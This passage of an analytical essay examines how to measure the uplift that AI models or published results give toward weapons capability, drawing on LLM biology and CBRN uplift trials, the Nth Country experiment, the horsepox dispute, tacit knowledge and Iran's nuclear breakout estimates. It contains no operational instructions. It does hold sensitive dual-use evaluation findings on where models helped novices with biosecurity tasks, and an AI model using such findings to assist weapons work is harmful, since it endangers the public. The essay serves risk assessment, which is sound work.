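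How much is avoidable depends on who is deciding. One developer can avoid its own 3.2 points, but a government that can stop all three developers can avoid 99.2, so adding up the developers' separate assessments would be a mistake for the government. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a related worry that if companies include models their competitors haven't released yet in the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

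A screener of experiments is in the same position as the government when it comes to its own approvals. If a biosafety committee has already approved nine results, those nine are part of the baseline for judging what refusing the tenth would achieve, but not for judging the combined effect of the committee's decisions, because the committee could have refused them.

### The Nth Country Experiment

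Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California measured a baseline directly by asking a few physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. They stood in for an unnamed "Nth country" that wanted a bomb but had no access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified US documents, has published what the government has released about the project.

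The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took about three years and roughly three person-years of effort. The physicists then submitted their design for a hypothetical test, and an experienced weapons designer told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

This was like a trial with a comparison group but no treatment group. It showed that a capable team could produce a credible design without classified information, but not how much that information would have helped. Access to it might have shortened the work from three years to a few months, and a measure based only on eventual success would miss this difference.

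The organisers took care to keep hints out of the baseline. The supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, because a raised eyebrow could have revealed that they were on the right track. But the physicists worked at a weapons laboratory with access to its computers, and their report included a section on possible security leaks that they had noticed there and in public writings. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not.

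The result applies only to a narrow kind of requester. When asked whether any three physicists could have produced the design, the laboratory's James Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Only one team took part, so the result doesn't show how often equally good teams would succeed. A design is also far from a weapon, and the National Security Archive notes that access to the nuclear material remains the main barrier to proliferation.

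Reviewers at the Department of Energy later censored every reference to the public works that the physicists had used. Anyone could in principle have found those works, but a list would spare the reader three years of finding out which ones mattered. If the reviewers were right to worry, a selection of public information can give uplift even to someone who already has access to all of it.

### The horsepox dispute

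In January 2018 the virologist David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues published their synthesis of horsepox, a virus related to smallpox that is not considered a serious threat to people. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier for somebody to bring back smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated in the 1970s. Defenders replied that the paper added little to what was known, because scientists had been synthesising smaller viruses since 2002 and specialists already expected that a pox virus could be synthesised too.

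The two sides were partly thinking of different requesters. A specialist who was already 95 per cent sure that the synthesis would work gained only 0.07 bits from learning that it had. Someone who knew less might have learned much more, and a sponsor who wouldn't pay for a doubtful project might pay for a proven one. The sponsor is like the player at the fair who stayed away until a test showed that a try was worth the £12 of time it took.

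They were also judging different decisions. Evans's team had to decide whether to do the experiment, whether to announce that it had worked, and whether to publish the details. News of the success was public by July 2017, so publication six months later could add only the details. Relative to a world in which nobody had done the experiment, publication was the last step of a larger change. The defenders' appeal to earlier syntheses resembles a comparison with the latest open model, in that each new virus seems a small advance on the one before.

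No one ran a trial comparing teams with and without the paper, and doing so with a dangerous target would have been indefensible. Before publication, assessors could have asked specialists how long a team of a given skill level would need with the paper's details and without them. The estimates would have been rough, but making them would have required both sides to specify the team and the baseline.

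## What uplift trials have found

Uplift trials replace the dangerous task with something safer, such as a written plan that nobody carries out, a set of test questions, or laboratory work with harmless materials. In the trials below, the treatment group has access to language models, and the comparison group has the internet without them.

The early trials found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper, some of them using a language model from the summer of 2023. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were with and without the model (p = 0.64). OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 didn't find a statistically significant gain either.

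The models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials.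 Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group did so.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
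| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in the main outcome runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, and a rise of 6.9 points would have doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but the work proved much harder than expected. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

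They therefore combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial. Access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86 per cent that language models help at all. The estimate is for one task, not for the whole workflow.

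The clearest gain was in growing cells. The model group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and the difference in success rates narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent succeeded with models and 63 per cent without (p = 0.025). That result deserves some caution, because people who attended that many sessions are not a random sample of either group, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

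### How far each participant got

A final success rate doesn't distinguish someone who stopped one step short from someone who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks (all except measuring liquids) into 22 steps and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. At every step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group got past it.

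This analysis comes closer than any of the other trials to measuring accumulated progress, because it records how far each person got instead of only whether they passed or failed. But it is easy to read too much into the result, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so a group that gets more people started may lead at every later step without any further advantage. If the 22 steps were separate coin tosses, a given group would lead at 21 or more by chance about once in 180,000 trials. In the extreme case, though, the 22 comparisons amount to four, one per task, and a given group would lead in all four by chance one time in sixteen. Even those four aren't independent, since the same people did all the tasks and had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus.

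Hong and colleagues' own analysis avoids this mistake by using only the furthest step each person reached. For each task, it estimates how much access to models multiplies the odds of getting further. The probability that the true effect is positive ranges from 81 to 96 per cent across the four tasks. These results suggest that access helps, but the method assumes that it multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step of a task. In assembling DNA, the model group led until the last step and then fell behind, which a single factor cannot show.

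The results also depend heavily on what counts as a step. The first two steps of every task record only that someone started and then made an attempt or asked for materials, whether or not the materials were right. Eight of the 22 comparisons therefore measure willingness to try at least as much as knowledge. Willingness matters for risk, since a person who never starts can't succeed, but someone more willing to try isn't necessarily closer to knowing how. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, gives the count as 16 out of 17, which suggests that the same work can be divided into steps in more than one way.

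Steps also don't always come in the order that the designers expect. For producing the virus, Hong and colleagues had set a milestone in advance to mark partial progress. Ten people in each group reached it, but 14 in the model group fully succeeded, so at least four of them had skipped it. (The researchers had lowered the bar for success after the trial, though before they knew who was in which group.) Judging requesters by that milestone would have underestimated how close some of them were to success.

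### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The DNA task at first seemed to show that the model group knew what to do but lacked the practical skill. In that group, 60 people asked for materials. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as asking for the correct ones, but only 12 of the 60 completed the task.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), however, re-examined the participants' notebooks and found that many of the 56 had asked for several sets of materials, with the correct ones among them. In their last attempt, only 33 people used a correct combination, and 29 of those also used a method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29. The higher figure may overstate beginners' practical skill, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that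 nobody can know how the others would have fared with the right materials.

The correction also affects the step-by-step analysis, which counted all 56 as passing the step "requested the correct materials". These counts cover only the model group. Without the same check on the internet group, it isn't clear whether the lead at that step would shrink or grow.

Choosing the materials was a purely computational problem, the kind on which a language model should be most useful. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners had little chance of noticing these errors. Participants also got less out of the models than they might have, since 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model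 to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Bad advice is easier to fix than a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice, and people would still have to carry it out.

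Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* did not expect the risk of a human-caused outbreak to rise in proportion to the uplift measured in the laboratory. They thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, such an outbreak would be about twice as likely.

### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found a much larger effect in work that people can do entirely on a computer. The study used eight sets of difficult biosecurity problems. Ten people without a scientific background worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds took on longer design and programming problems, most doing one problem under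 one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.5.

The gain appeared in seven of the eight sets. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices averaged 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent without. Experts without models averaged 22 per cent, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone mostly did better than novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices with models scored 25 per cent. The participants evidently didn't use much of the help the models could offer, or abandoned correct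 answers.

The study also tracked progress over time, which makes it useful for measuring how knowledge accumulates. Participants recorded their best current answer and their confidence in it at regular intervals. With models, scores kept rising through the session in most of the sets, while without models they hardly changed.

Participants who said they were completely certain were right about 45 per cent of the time with models and 35 per cent without. Certainty without knowledge can inflate the IIL of a stand-in model, and it is evidently common in humans too, which is a reason for caution in applying IIL to people.

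The effect may be smaller than it appears. Only ten people produced most of the written answers, and some participants had experience testing language models. Everyone knew whether they had access to models, so expectations may have affected how hard they tried. A few people found some of the questions online. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 5 and 28 per cent.

### Why the two results are compatible

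The two trials used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference in results. Part of the difference arises because the trials report different measures. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of probabilities, with a range for a typical task that ends at 2.62, while Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio, with an interval that begins at 2.63. Starting from an accuracy of 5 per cent, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to probability ratios of about 2.4 to 5.3, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

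The success rates without a model also differ. In the laboratory, 55 per cent of the internet group learned to grow cells, so help could have multiplied that rate by at most about 1.8. Almost no one without a model solved the computer problems, so a large ratio was possible.

The rest of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured success. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study only had to give a correct answer, while those in the laboratory needed several correct answers, had to recognise and discard the wrong ones, and then had to do the work by hand. Chan and colleagues compare the two studies and suggest that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The overall results fit that suggestion, but many participants failed at a digital step in the DNA task, so how much a model helps with one computer task is a poor guide to how much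 it helps with another.

### Help with a first plan and help with a revision

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, examined written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Their "threshold exceedance" framework requires researchers to define in advance who counts as a non-expert, which scenarios to test, and how much improvement counts as material. They applied it to an unreleased model with 527 participants who had limited technical training (the groups in their table add up to 531).

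One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second. Another planned without the model and then stopped, and a third used the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues measure generative uplift, or how much the model helps someone create a plan, by comparing first-day plans made with and without it. They measure revisionist uplift, or how much the model helps someone improve an existing plan, by comparing the first group's plans before and after revision. Technical and operational experts scored every plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

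Uplift counted as material only if at least one score improved by 10 per cent or more of its scale in both comparisons, and both improvements were statistically significant after correcting for testing many scores. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The chemical plans improved in some operational respects when people revised them, but not in technical quality. In at least one area, the model had significant but opposite effects on creating and revising plans, so averaging them would have been misleading.

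Gupta and colleagues also had experts rate the model's instruction. The experts rated it as equal to or better than that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 68 per cent of the radiological ones. Despite the similar ratings, only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Good instruction adds little if people can produce an equally good plan using the internet.

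The separation matters for a requester with a history, who is more like someone revising a plan than someone starting one. But the revision half of the design is the weaker half, because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. The comparison therefore can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work. A fourth group that revised with only the internet would have made that possible.

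The standard is also strict because a model must pass in both comparisons. A model that greatly helped people create plans, but did nothing for those who already had one, would not have counted as giving material uplift. The scores are expert opinions about plans that nobody carried out, which Gupta and colleagues regard as unavoidable in this kind of research. They report that Amazon changed the model's training and content filters after the radiological result, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the test.

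### Novices or experts

All three trials recruited people with little relevant training. Some critics think this is the wrong group to study, because experts should benefit from better models first. An expert knows what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. By the time a model can guide a beginner through a whole procedure, trained people may already have used models for years to get past the one or two obstacles that stopped them. On this view, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will recognize the risk too late.

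Two past attacks give the argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory.

A small gain for novices can matter as much as a large gain for specialists because there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use such help to cause harm, and that a country has 50 million novices and 50,000 specialists. It then has an average of 500 dangerous novices and 0.5 dangerous specialists. If each makes one attempt, raising every specialist's chance of success by 20 percentage points adds an average of 0.1 successful attacks, as does raising every novice's chance by 0.02 percentage points. Many specialists also have less to gain.

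The two sides are partly answering different questions. Experts may well gain first even if novices eventually account for more of the danger, so a trial meant as an early warning should recruit people with some training, while an estimate of total risk needs both groups. The example also shows that a null result in novices can settle little. Hong and colleagues' trial could easily have missed a rise of five percentage points, and no trial of realistic size could detect a rise of 0.02.

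The existing results fit the claim that experts benefit first, but they don't test it. Zhang and colleagues' participants often did worse than the models they were using, and people better at judging the models' answers would presumably have fallen less far short. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed how much the models helped people grow cells. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so they were comparing only people with little or no such experience.

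Trials with experts are harder to run because experts differ so much from one another. Researchers could give each expert one task with a model and a similar task without it, then compare that expert's two results. Half would have to start with the model and half without, so that practice didn't favour either condition. The main obstacle would be finding two tasks of equal difficulty, especially across specialities.

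### Access to a model and a record of results

None of these trials measured what a particular series of results adds. People with access to a model choose their own questions, so two members of the same group can finish with entirely different information. The trial estimates the average effect of access, which also reflects the questions nobody thought to ask and the wrong answers people believed. A screener wants to know the effect of a specific series of experimental results, most of which will be true. An average of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task therefore can't estimate the effect for someone who holds ten informative findings.

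The only set of problems in Zhang and colleagues' study that showed no gain is closer to the screener's question. In a long virology design problem, participants averaged 0.53 out of 1 with models and 0.58 without. Every participant had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models helped less because participants had to read the right source but not search for it. If so, most of the help came from the paper's finding, and access to a model added little. They didn't test this explanation, and the problem was also flawed because participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and models sometimes refused to answer.

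Giving the paper to only half of each group would have tested this. The same design could measure how results combine, using a harmless target and four groups: one given neither of two results, one given only the first, one given only the second, and one given both. Suppose 5 per cent succeed with neither, 6 per cent with the first, 7 per cent with the second and 20 per cent with both. Separately, the results add 1 and 2 points, but together they add 15, so the combination accounts for the other 12, which measure synergy in successes instead of bits. Detecting a combined effect takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting a simple difference of the same size between two groups. Ten results would have 1,024 possible combinations, so researchers could test only a few chosen sets.

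Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial accumulated experimental results. They could try each task as often as they liked and learned from the outcome of each attempt. Among those who succeeded in growing cells, the median number of attempts was three with models and four without. Researchers can't tell from the records how much participants learned from each failed attempt, because people who tried more often may also have been more determined or less skilled. Researchers could measure this in a trial by returning the measurements to some participants, chosen at random, and withholding them from the rest, as a screener does when it refuses a request.

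## From knowledge to capability: measuring what is still missing

Two requesters can gain equally from the same results and still differ greatly in how much they need to achieve the capability. *Closeness* means how little a requester still needs, whatever the source of their progress. To estimate it, a screener has to count what the requester learned at university or from a friend, as well as the results the screener approved.

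The lock is too simple an example here, because a player who knows the setting has little left to do. Suppose instead that a potter wants to reproduce a lost glaze. She has to identify its minerals, obtain them, find the right proportions, build a suitable kiln and fire the pots correctly.

### Steps, time, cost and probability

A screener could express closeness as the number of steps left, the time left, the cost left or the probability of success. These measures can rank the same two people differently. Suppose Ann has finished everything except the firing, a skill that takes a year's practice and that only one potter in five masters. Ben is an expert at firing, but he still has to obtain the minerals, build the kiln and fire the pots. Each step takes him a week and has a 90 per cent chance of working.

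| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left | 1 | 3 |
| Time left | 1 year | 3 weeks |
| Cost left | £500 | £5,000 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 73% |

Counting the remaining steps is the easiest measure, but an errand and a year's apprenticeship each count as one step, and splitting a step in two raises the total. Time and cost depend on each other, since a rich requester can pay to finish sooner. The probability of success is the most useful measure for estimating harm, but it has to be stated for a given deadline and budget. Ann's 20 per cent chance applies to a year of practice, and her chance within three weeks is close to nil.

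### A chain of five steps

If every step is necessary and the requester gets one attempt at each, the probability of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ once the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Chance at each step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All five at 50% | 3.1% |
| One at 90%, four at 50% | 5.6% |
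| Two at 90%, three at 50% | 10.1% |
| Three at 90%, two at 50% | 18.2% |
| Four at 90%, one at 50% | 32.8% |
| All five at 90% | 59.0% |
| Four at 90%, one impossible | 0% |

Raising the chance of success at one step from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.8. The first such improvement adds 2.5 percentage points and the last adds 26.2, much as the last test of the lock mattered most. A result that solves one step therefore gives much more uplift to someone who has mastered the other steps than to a beginner.

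The bottom row shows a weakness of using probability alone. A potter who is good at four steps but can't get one of the minerals has the same zero chance of success as someone who has never touched clay. But if a shop starts selling the mineral, and the missing step also rises to 90 per cent, the potter's chance goes from zero to 59 per cent. A screener should therefore also ask how high the probability would go if somebody removed the obstacle.

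An analyst can easily put the wrong numbers into the product, such as average success rates for a whole population. Suppose that half of all potters can do every step and the other half can do none. The average success rate is then 50 per cent at each of the five steps, but 50 per cent of potters also complete all five, because anyone who completes the first will complete the others. Multiplying the five averages would give 3.1 per cent, which badly underestimates the competent half's chance of success.

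Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A potter who can try each step three times, and can tell whether a try has worked, has an 87.5 per cent chance at each step and 51 per cent overall. If she can't tell until the end whether the glaze came out right, she has to repeat the whole process and needs 22 complete runs for a better than even chance. A result that only shows which step went wrong can therefore bring a requester much closer to success.

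### Alternative routes

A missing mineral stops the potter only if she has no other way to get the glaze. Suppose she also has a 50 per cent chance of finding a supplier who sells it ready-mixed. Mixing it herself takes three steps at 50 per cent each, which gives 12.5 per cent. If the two attempts are independent, her chance of getting the glaze either way is 1 − (0.875 × 0.5), or 56 per cent. She still needs the kiln and the firing, so her overall chance is a quarter of that, about 14 per cent. The supplier helps her more than raising any two of the original steps to 90 per cent would. If one mineral is unobtainable, the supplier raises her overall chance from zero to 12.5 per cent.

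A *dependency graph* records both the necessary steps and the alternatives. It is a diagram with a box for each thing the requester needs and arrows that show what depends on what. Some boxes require everything that leads into them, while others require only one of several things. The potter's graph looks like this when written as a table:

| To get this | The potter needs |
|---|---|
| The glazed pot | The mixture **and** a kiln **and** a correct firing |
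| The mixture | A ready-mixed version **or** her own |
| Her own mixture | The names of the minerals **and** a supply of them **and** the proportions |

The graph prevents double counting. Someone who treated making and buying as independent routes, with chances of success of 3.1 and 12.5 per cent, would calculate a total of 15.2 per cent. This is too high because both routes fail if the kiln fails.

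The graph also helps estimate the time left. The potter can build the kiln while she works on the mixture, so the time left is the length of the longest path through the graph. If the mixture takes six weeks, the kiln eight and the firing one, she needs nine weeks. A result that saves her four weeks on the mixture doesn't reduce that total, because she still has to wait for the kiln.

Leakage measures such as IIL apply only to the boxes that contain knowledge, which here are the names of the minerals and their proportions. They don't measure whether she has a kiln or can fire it.

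### Skill that is hard to write down

Firing a kiln well depends largely on *tacit knowledge*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi. They define explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be put into words or symbols, which people can store and copy, and tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into that form and perhaps nobody can. Most cyclists, for instance, know how to balance but could not explain how.

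*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge is crucial even in a field with extensive written theory. If design stopped and the designers trained no successors, anyone who resumed it would partly have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the historical evidence. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

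These comparisons don't isolate the effect of skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce the nuclear material in a country devastated by war. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists other requirements, including money, processing plants and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Nobody knows how long the Soviet physicists would have taken without the stolen description, so the delays don't show that it was of little use.

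Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons. In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she attributes the success or failure of weapons programmes to intangible factors such as management and the organisation of work, and argues that secrecy makes it harder for knowledge to spread. She developed the argument in a 2014 book, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. The book describes written documents as incomplete stores of knowledge that readers have to interpret and adapt. Egert mentions a contested influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was published as an eight-page paper. The book also recounts that the United States spent almost three decades on a biological weapons programme without producing a weapon that suited its military needs.

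However, a requester can often acquire the missing skill. Ouagrham-Gormley herself distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People could put the first kind into words but pass it on only through direct contact, so a teacher can convey at least this kind. The second kind is too complex or unconscious to express and takes long collaboration to acquire. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis contending that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier, because current AI models can accurately guide a user through hazardous laboratory work. They also describe junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with the help of an AI system called CRISPR-GPT. But a person who receives accurate guidance may still fail at the work, and the CRISPR-GPT users were already researchers.

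An organised group can recruit people who have the skill, and Chan and colleagues expect such groups to turn information into working capacity more easily than lone individuals. Britain's experience suggests that having a few experienced people doesn't remove the delay, though it may well shorten it.

Automation is the most serious challenge to the tacit-knowledge argument. Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the assumption that new machines steadily reduce the need for skill. But Chan and colleagues report three laboratory experiments in which programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. Once a robot can perform a step, the instructions are in a file that anyone with the same equipment can copy. Somebody still has to maintain the robot and notice when it goes wrong.

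In the 2016 discussion, Eden asked whether the book's argument would still hold given new gene-editing tools, and proposed examining which skills a tool requires and which it makes unnecessary. That seems more useful than a general conclusion about tacit knowledge, because the answer can differ from step to step. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend separately measuring how much AI helps with finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Each of these activities could have its own box in a dependency graph.

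### How the definition of success changes the distance

Another contributor to the discussion, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objects that Ouagrham-Gormley's book never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. The Soviet programme was already close to causing a disaster while still far from what an army wanted, and it went on struggling for years to produce proper battlefield weapons.

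MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. A screener who measures how far a requester is from a reliable military weapon may therefore overlook someone who would settle for a crude one.

### Doing an experiment and reading about it

A requester who performs an experiment can gain skill that someone who only reads the result can't. A potter who fires fifty test pots learns to judge her kiln, even if the laboratory never sends her the chemical analysis. Someone who receives only the analysis learns what the glaze contains but doesn't get any better at firing it. The two could have the same results in their histories and still differ greatly in closeness.

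This affects what a screener should control. A requester who does the work gains practice even if the screener withholds the measurements. If a contractor does the work and sends back the measurements, the requester gains only the information, and the contractor becomes more skilled.

Skill can also fade, unlike a written result. MacKenzie and Spinardi observe that tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it die, and Egert recounts that the cult Aum Shinrikyo lost some of this knowledge when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. A requester's closeness can therefore decrease even while their history grows.

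### Nuclear breakout time

The best-known official measure of closeness is *breakout time*, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon. Governments have used it mainly to discuss Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran's breakout time before an interim agreement in 2013 was two to three months, and under the full agreement of 2015 it was about 12 months. After the United States left the agreement, Iran stopped observing many of its limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives later American estimates of as little as one week in March 2022 and "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

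Material is only one branch of the graph, because a country also has to design and build the weapon. When the 2015 negotiations ended, US intelligence thought that design and construction would take Iran a year and could happen while it produced the material. In April 2022 an American official still estimated about a year, allowing for "assessed knowledge gaps" and the fastest reasonable way to close them. Breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon, had fallen from a year to a week, but if the two branches could still run in parallel, the time to a finished weapon had hardly changed.

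Breakout time was useful to the negotiators for a different reason. Inspectors can watch the large facilities needed to produce the material, and the Arms Control Association notes that the later work is easier to hide. A long breakout time therefore gives other governments a chance to respond. According to the Congressional Research Service, one American official called it "a useful metric to help quantify" negotiating goals and said that it also helped make the political case for the agreement. The Service concludes in the same briefing that breakout doesn't accurately measure Iran's nuclear weapons capability.

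Estimates for the rest of the work vary much more. The International Crisis Group estimates 6 to 18 months once the material is ready, depending on how far Iran's past research had progressed. An Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 put the whole weapon at about two years, and in 2023 the most senior American general said "several months" without explaining his assumptions. What Iran's scientists knew was thus one of the main things forecasters had to guess.

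Breakout time also cannot measure progress made after it reaches zero. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* estimated that Iran, whose breakout time was already zero, could have a crude weapon within several months.

Breakout time depends partly on skill. American officials thought that if Iran had returned to the 2015 limits, its estimated breakout time would have risen again but stayed below a year, because Iranian engineers had gained experience with more advanced equipment. The agreement could limit equipment and material, but the Arms Control Association says such restrictions "cannot undo that knowledge".

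The calculation also assumes that Iran would use the facilities it had declared, although the US government long considered secret ones more likely. It needs current data too, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes for the United Nations, has not been able to check Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency doesn't know the exact location of one enrichment plant. In the same report, which The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* also quotes, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use.

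### Judging how far past work had advanced

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) comes much nearer to measuring knowledge. Its purpose was to settle what past work Iran had done that was relevant to building a weapon. The agency assessed 12 areas separately, then assessed them as a whole by considering the nature, amount and coherence of the same information over time.

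The United States Institute of Peace's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reproduces the agency's main finding, that Iran's activities had not advanced beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain relevant skills and capabilities. The agency had no credible indications of relevant work after 2009. Describing a stage in words avoids false precision, but it can't show how much difference one more experiment would make.

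The agency had only part of the history. In three of the 12 areas it had received no new information since 2011, and it judged that Iran's alterations to one site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* says the agency merely repeated its earlier evidence for most of the areas. The agency described some of Iran's calculations as incomplete and fragmented. But assessors who see only some of a requester's work cannot easily tell whether the gaps are in the work or in their record of it.

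The agency also concentrated on the one route to a weapon that the evidence pointed to. That is a sensible use of inspectors' time, but the finding has less bearing on other routes.

Iran said that several of the activities had civilian or conventional military purposes, and the agency accepted that some of the technology had such uses. Purpose mattered to the agency because it was investigating whether Iran had run a weapons programme. Purpose matters less when measuring how close a country is to a weapon, since engineers who learn something for a harmless reason still know it. The agency also reported that a foreign expert, who had spent much of his career in another country's weapons programme, was in Iran from 1996 to 2001. Iran confirmed this but said he had come for unrelated work. A screener would still want to know what he taught.

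Two American statements about Iran are compatible when each step is considered separately. The Congressional Research Service reports an assessment from before the 2015 agreement that Iran had not mastered all the necessary technologies. In 2016 the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran faced no "insurmountable technical barriers". In the five-step chain, this means that no step had a probability of zero, but some were still well below 100 per cent.

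### When nobody can name the target

These judgements had the advantage that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is and that one can work. For biology, Chan and colleagues say AI developers and policymakers have not agreed on clear boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest risks.

Some dangers become apparent only after research has begun. Scientists were already making mirror images of biological molecules for useful purposes, such as more stable medicines. In December 2024, a group of them called for a moratorium on research into mirror life because they feared that complete organisms made of these molecules could evade immune defences and spread. Nobody has made such an organism, and scientists think mirror bacteria may be decades away. A screener who drew up a list of targets in 2014 would probably have left mirror life out, and would have scored the early results as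 harmless.

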